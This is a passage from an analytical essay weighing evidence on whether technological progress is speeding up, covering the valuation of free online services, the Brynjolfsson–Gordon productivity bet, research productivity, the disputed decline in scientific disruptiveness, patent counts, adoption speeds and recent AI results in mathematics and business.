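Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure these benefits in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019). They asked large numbers of Americans whether they would give up a service for a set period in exchange for money, and varied the amount. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 to go without email and $3,600 to go without digital maps. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but the researchers paid some people to stay off Facebook. In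 2016 the median price for a month without it was $48.

The figure for search engines is more than a quarter of American output per person, so the missing benefits could be large. But someone who names a price for giving up email imagines everyone else keeping it, and might lose their job without it. The price therefore partly measures how much people have come to depend on email rather than how much better off it has made them. Gordon's question about running water has the same weakness.

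Even generous estimates of the value of free online services don't necessarily mean that growth has sped up. In a separate paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that counting Facebook's free benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. By Gordon's figures, productivity growth fell by 1.2 points after 2004, so it would take at least eleven new services as valuable as Facebook to offset that. Search engines are worth much more to people than Facebook, but they were already widely used by 2004.

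Output statistics also missed many benefits of earlier inventions. They left out the rest a housewife gained when she no longer had to carry 35 tons of water a year, and the value of saving a child's life with clean water. If the missing benefits were as large in 1920 as they are now, including them would raise growth in both periods and leave Gordon's comparison much the same. Free digital services are a good reason to distrust the recent figures, but nobody has shown that the error has grown enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

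### Waiting for the payoff

New technologies can also take decades to affect output. The economic historian Paul David argued this about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and saved a little fuel. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build cheaper single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* summarizes David's finding that this reorganization took almost half a century.

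Brynjolfsson expects AI to follow a similar course, which he calls a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money on training and new procedures, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he said that electricity took about thirty years to deliver its full benefits, and that AI should be faster because people need no special equipment or skills to use it.

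This is a good reason not to judge AI by today's statistics, but it is a much weaker defense of computers. Businesses have used them since about 1960, and their long-delayed boom arrived in the late 1990s. Krugman warns against relying on electrification alone, because the computer boom ended disappointingly early. Long delays are also a problem for the claim that daily life is changing faster and faster. If people still need thirty years to reorganize their work around a new technology, faster invention won't change their lives much faster.

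Morris rejects the idea of a slowdown more firmly. He told 80,000 Hours that the economists who see one "are wrong" because they look mainly at the richest countries, whose industrial economies have matured. As the same technologies spread, Japan, Korea and China grew by up to 10 percent a year. He also thinks fundamental change can come well before growth. Someone watching a demonstration of James Watt's steam engine in 1776 could not have guessed that it would lead to a world of billions of people, and Morris believes we are in the same position with computers and AI.

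The first part of Morris's reply doesn't really answer Gordon, who is writing about the country at the technological frontier, while China grew fast largely by adopting what others had already invented. The comparison with Watt is fair as a warning, but Morris chose a machine that succeeded. Passengers on the first Concorde flights may also have thought they were seeing the future of travel, but Concorde was retired in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

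### The debate in 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, many of them without paying, which makes the problem of free services more important. In 2020 Brynjolfsson bet Gordon $400 that productivity in American private businesses outside farming would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year through 2029. McAfee gives the exact terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. By Gordon's figure, growth had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

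Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*, a Greek newspaper article, puts average productivity growth since 2020 at over 2 percent a year. Stanford's Brynjolfsson estimates a higher figure for US productivity growth in 2025, about 2.7 percent, and thinks companies are moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase." The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the data are noisy, that much of the growth may come from building data centers, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

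Other economists doubt there is a productivity boom. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It rose by only 0.2 percent in a year. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. They are now letting these workers go, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

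The bet is also a weak test of AI's effect on growth. If growth averaged 2 percent over the first six years, Brynjolfsson would need only about 1.5 percent a year after that to win. According to McAfee, their colleague Daniel Rock thinks any effect of AI in the current figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because chatbots and similar systems are too new to show up. The bet's threshold of 1.8 percent is also well below the 2.3 percent that Gordon found for 1891 to 1972, so Gordon could lose and still be right that the earlier period was better.

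Forecasts of AI's economic effects over the next decade differ widely. Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labor and capital, by a total of about 0.55 percent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI abilities are improving extremely fast, but consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year much more reasonable than growth above 10 percent over the next 10 to 15 years. Even 4 percent would be faster than growth in any of Gordon's periods. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence that generative AI is useful across the economy and is also a new method of invention. If so, it could speed up work on other technologies, including home heating and transport.

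Gordon told Marketplace in 2025 that AI was "not going to be a revolution," and that smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks. He added that he would be happy to be surprised. By 2026, according to Philenews, he was predicting that AI would transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar occupations within five years.

The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "transform" means something fairly mild. Gordon compares the change with the effect of Microsoft Excel, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts. If AI eliminated even half of the occupations he has in mind within five years, work would change faster than at any time in the century he considers the most revolutionary. Farming, by comparison, took about a century to shrink from 40 percent of American jobs to less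 than 2 percent.

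## Measures of patents, research effort and speed of adoption

Arguments about plumbing and smartphones depend on how much people value each invention. Some researchers have tried to measure invention more directly, by counting innovations and patents or by comparing research results with their cost. Many of these measures fall over time when divided by the number of people, researchers or papers, even where the totals keep rising.

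### Innovations per person

If technology had no limit, each generation would have more to build on and should invent more per person than the last. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy laboratory, tested this in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), using 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events each year by world population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaks in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people and falls to about 6 by 1999. He concluded that technology was already at 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

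Huebner's curve describes inventiveness per person, which can fall while the world invents more in total. Multiplying the curve by world population gives about 21 events in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 37 in 1999. So by Huebner's own figures, the total pace of innovation nearly doubled in the century after the per-person peak. The curve also implies that the total fell to about 23 by 2024, not much above its level in the 1870s, which is very hard to believe.

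Huebner knew that much of the world's population growth was in poor countries that contributed few inventions, so he also counted patents granted to Americans per million Americans. These peaked around 1916. According to Reason (2005), they had halved by 1985 but were back at 75 percent of the peak by 1999. Huebner thought the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential. But the recovery continued, and in 2019 US residents received about 167,000 patents for inventions, or roughly 510 per million people, while no ten-year average on Huebner's chart reaches 400. His second bell curve therefore no longer fits the data, though the increase doesn't prove Americans became more inventive, since changes in the law also made patents easier to get.

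Kurzweil told *New Scientist* in 2005 that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and so couldn't measure innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to Kurzweil's own charts of milestones. In a published reply, the futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where the people who compile such lists don't notice it. That could be true but would be hard to test.

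Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) reached a different result using a different list. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, they used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, ending in 1999. They found that innovations per person had increased greatly over the very long run. The rate rose substantially in the United States over the past two centuries, but stagnated in Britain after the Industrial Revolution and in Germany after the 1930s.

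Wikipedia probably has more articles about minor inventions from the 1980s than from the 1780s, which would exaggerate the rise. Buera and colleagues checked their counts against patents, but only across countries and only for recent decades, so they can't rule out this bias. Neither list is enough to determine whether the average person has become more inventive.

### Research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with the research effort behind it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They usually estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which also converts spending on laboratories and equipment into an equivalent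 number of people.

Computer chips are their best-known example of falling research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. The amount of effort that produced 35 percent annual growth in 1971 would have produced only about 2 percent in 2014. Moore's law appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which doesn't show the 18-fold increase in research effort needed to sustain that growth.

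| What improved | Period | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, narrow measure of research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7 years |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% | 20 years |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | just over 5% | about 13 years |

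The results for medicine are less uniform. Bloom and colleagues estimated how many years of life each clinical trial on cancer saved per 100,000 people. The figure rose substantially in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Progress in a field can therefore become easier for a while, perhaps after a new method arrives, as Kurzweil would expect.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity. Its estimate implies that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

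One can object to measuring progress in percentages. Twenty-one and a half doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Measured by transistors added per year, a unit of research effort achieved roughly 165,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues chose percentages because standard growth models assume that a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. Their results are strong evidence against that assumption, but weaker evidence that researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

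Chips also look better when measured by how much harder each improvement makes the next. Research effort rose by only about 14 percent per doubling of transistors. In the terms of Roodman's model, each 1 percent improvement raised the research effort needed for the next by about 0.2 percent, compared with about 3 percent for the American economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because chips improved so quickly.

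### Does falling research productivity refute Kurzweil?

Chip research is a good example of the feedback Kurzweil describes between progress and spending. Better chips created larger markets, and companies spent part of the revenue on developing the next generation.

The data give much less support to the idea that better tools make the next stage easier. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers than engineers in 1971, yet they needed 18 times as much effort for the same percentage gain. Better tools may still have helped a great deal, since effort might have had to rise a hundredfold without them. But the growing difficulty of the problems outweighed any help from the tools.

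Kurzweil's equations fit the evidence even less well. In his 2005 appendix, the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to the resources spent on computing. If we use research effort as a measure of those resources, an 18-fold increase should have made chips improve 18 times as fast. The number of transistors on a chip would then have doubled about every 40 days by 2014, but it still doubled about every two years.

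Bloom and colleagues don't refute the claim that computing improves exponentially, but they argue that it does so only as long as research effort keeps increasing.

### Less disruptive papers and patents

Another group of researchers tried to measure how far each discovery breaks with earlier work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used an index based on citations in the five years after publication. If later papers cite a discovery but ignore the work it built on, the index treats it as disruptive. If they cite both, it treats the discovery as consolidating. The formula is

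CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the discovery, B the number that cite both it and its sources, and R the number that cite only its sources. With 10, 5 and 15 such papers, the score is 5/30, or about 0.17. Scores range from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a Nobel-winning 1965 paper that extended an existing theorem about electrons scores −0.22.

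The average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year stayed nearly constant, while the total number of publications grew enormously. Even taken at face value, the result shows that major breakthroughs continued at a steady rate.

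The index is seriously unreliable when a database lists no references for a paper, because B and R are then zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score from the original charts of the distribution, although the averages included them. Without these entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers and 100 patents listed without references and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

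The original analysis of patents also ignored citations to any patent from before 1976, so a 1980 patent that cited 13 of these older patents appeared to cite nothing. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, calculated that this explained 88 percent of the reported decline in patents' disruptiveness. When they restored the missing citations and allowed for a change in patent law, they found that the number of highly disruptive patents had more than doubled since 1980.

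Longer reference lists also push scores toward zero, because a paper that cites more sources gives later papers more chances to cite one of them. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli adjusted for this and other changes and found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

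Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was worse. It included millions of items that would not be expected to cite research, such as editorials, obituaries and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used for their main analysis of papers, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' correction for papers without references to their own data, the score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

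A fall of 0.082 is statistically significant, but it is only about a fifth of the original declines in the social and physical sciences. The model also adjusts for changes in citation habits, so data errors may not explain all of the difference.

*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026. In their new title, the critics say only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, though their university, VUB, still says that almost all of it disappears once the errors are corrected. The lead researcher, Vincent Ginis, added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that the decline is large and that more than 100 other studies support it. *The Economist* considered the question unresolved.

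*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory whose authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, lists those other studies. Most of the 105 studies report a decline, with exceptions such as AI research after 2014. Many use similar citation indexes, so they may share the same flaws. A few don't use citations and find a decline among car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, so database errors are unlikely to explain everything. But the first works in any collection have few predecessors to resemble, so a measure of this kind may fall as almost any collection grows.

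The index may not be a good measure of progress. The New World points out that it would give a low score to the 2021 paper on predicting protein structures with AI, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Kurzweil's law also doesn't predict that new work will make old work irrelevant. If each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, later papers should often cite both the new work and the old, and the index would count that as consolidation.

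### Breakthrough patents and the number of patents

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy identified breakthroughs by comparing the wording of American patents since 1840, rather than by using citations. They rated a patent as important if its text differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of later ones, as one would expect if it introduced an idea that others took up. They classed the top tenth as breakthroughs.

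Breakthroughs per person came in three waves, the first in the late nineteenth century, the second in the 1920s and early 1930s, and the third beginning late in the twentieth century with computing and genetics. This fits neither Huebner's decline nor a steady acceleration. But Kelly and colleagues first subtracted each year's average score, because the language of patents changes over time. Their index therefore can't show whether the average patent became more or less important, and a year with more patents will tend to have more breakthroughs.

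Other text-based measures give a different result. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Donald Bowen and colleagues, which found that the average disruptive potential of patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Both findings can be true if the number of breakthroughs rose while the number of ordinary patents rose even faster.

Bellina and colleagues found that the total number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, not hyperbolically. The number of distinct technology codes, which patent examiners use to classify what an invention does, grew only linearly until 1980. In their fitted model, about 821 new patents now accompany each new code. Inventors seem to be combining existing capabilities in more and more ways while adding new capabilities at a much steadier pace.

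In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) fitted a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2027, but only to patents from 1980 to 2010. Growth had been exponential during the Industrial Revolution and slower than exponential for much of the following period. They also showed that the singularity can disappear if inventions become obsolete, because inventors then have a limited stock of useful ideas to combine.

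Later data rule out their hyperbola, which implies that the total number of patents would more than quadruple between the end of 2010 and June 2024. The Patent Office's numbering rose from just under 7.9 million to 12 million in that time, an increase of about half.

### Years to reach a quarter of Americans

A popular chart shows each new technology taking less time than the last to reach a quarter of the American population. Kurzweil used a version of it in *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that technology adoption is speeding up. The table gives the chart's usual figures and other defensible starting dates.

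| Technology | Start in the chart | Years to reach a quarter | Alternative start | Years from that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | – | – |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920, commercial broadcasting | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1946, postwar sales | 6 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | – | – |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1973, first handheld call | 23 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 | 1969, first link of the Internet's predecessor | 29 |

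The chart counts radio and television from early patents or demonstrations, but mobile phones from the first commercial service. If each technology is counted from when ordinary people could start using it, radio took 8 years, television 6, mobile phones 13 and the Web 7. There is no clear acceleration after 1920. The Web also had an easier start, because many of its first users already had a computer and a telephone line, while the telephone company had to run a wire to every house.

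The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled much broader data for *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Their study is better evidence of faster adoption than the American chart because it includes many more countries and estimates the delays consistently.

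But a technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri found in a 2018 paper that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how widely people used it. How widely people use technologies matters for living standards. In Buera and colleagues' model, barriers to adoption explain nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person between countries by 1900.

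### AI in mathematics and in business

The clearest recent acceleration in research is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The yearly rate was therefore more than sixty times the average for that period.

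Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. AI's success therefore did not come from targeting conjectures that a single counterexample could disprove.

This is a huge speedup on any reasonable measure, but at the same pace, mathematicians and AI systems would resolve the remaining 68 problems in just over a year. After that, extending the trend would require a new list. The count also leaves out how much computing the proofs required. Without that, one can't calculate research productivity in Bloom's sense, or tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from greater effort.

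AI has spread through businesses more slowly. Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of US businesses were using it four years after the release of ChatGPT. AI passed the popular chart's threshold faster than the Web did if the count starts at that release, but it took about seventy years if the count starts with the first AI programs of the 1950s. The chart, however, counts people rather than businesses. A company can count as a user even if it uses AI for very little of its work.

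Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

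The contrast between mathematics and business fits their argument. A computer can check a proof, and nobody has to retrain staff or rebuild a factory before accepting it. The Census figures also show AI use above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, far above the average. Most firms can buy the same AI models, so the gap must come from how useful the models are for each firm's work and how easily the firm can change.

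The argument is weaker as a forecast because new companies don't have to reorganize. A firm that uses AI for most of its work from the start could take customers from older competitors before they adapt. Adoption could then speed up considerably in software, where starting a company is cheap, while hospitals and power grids continue to change slowly.
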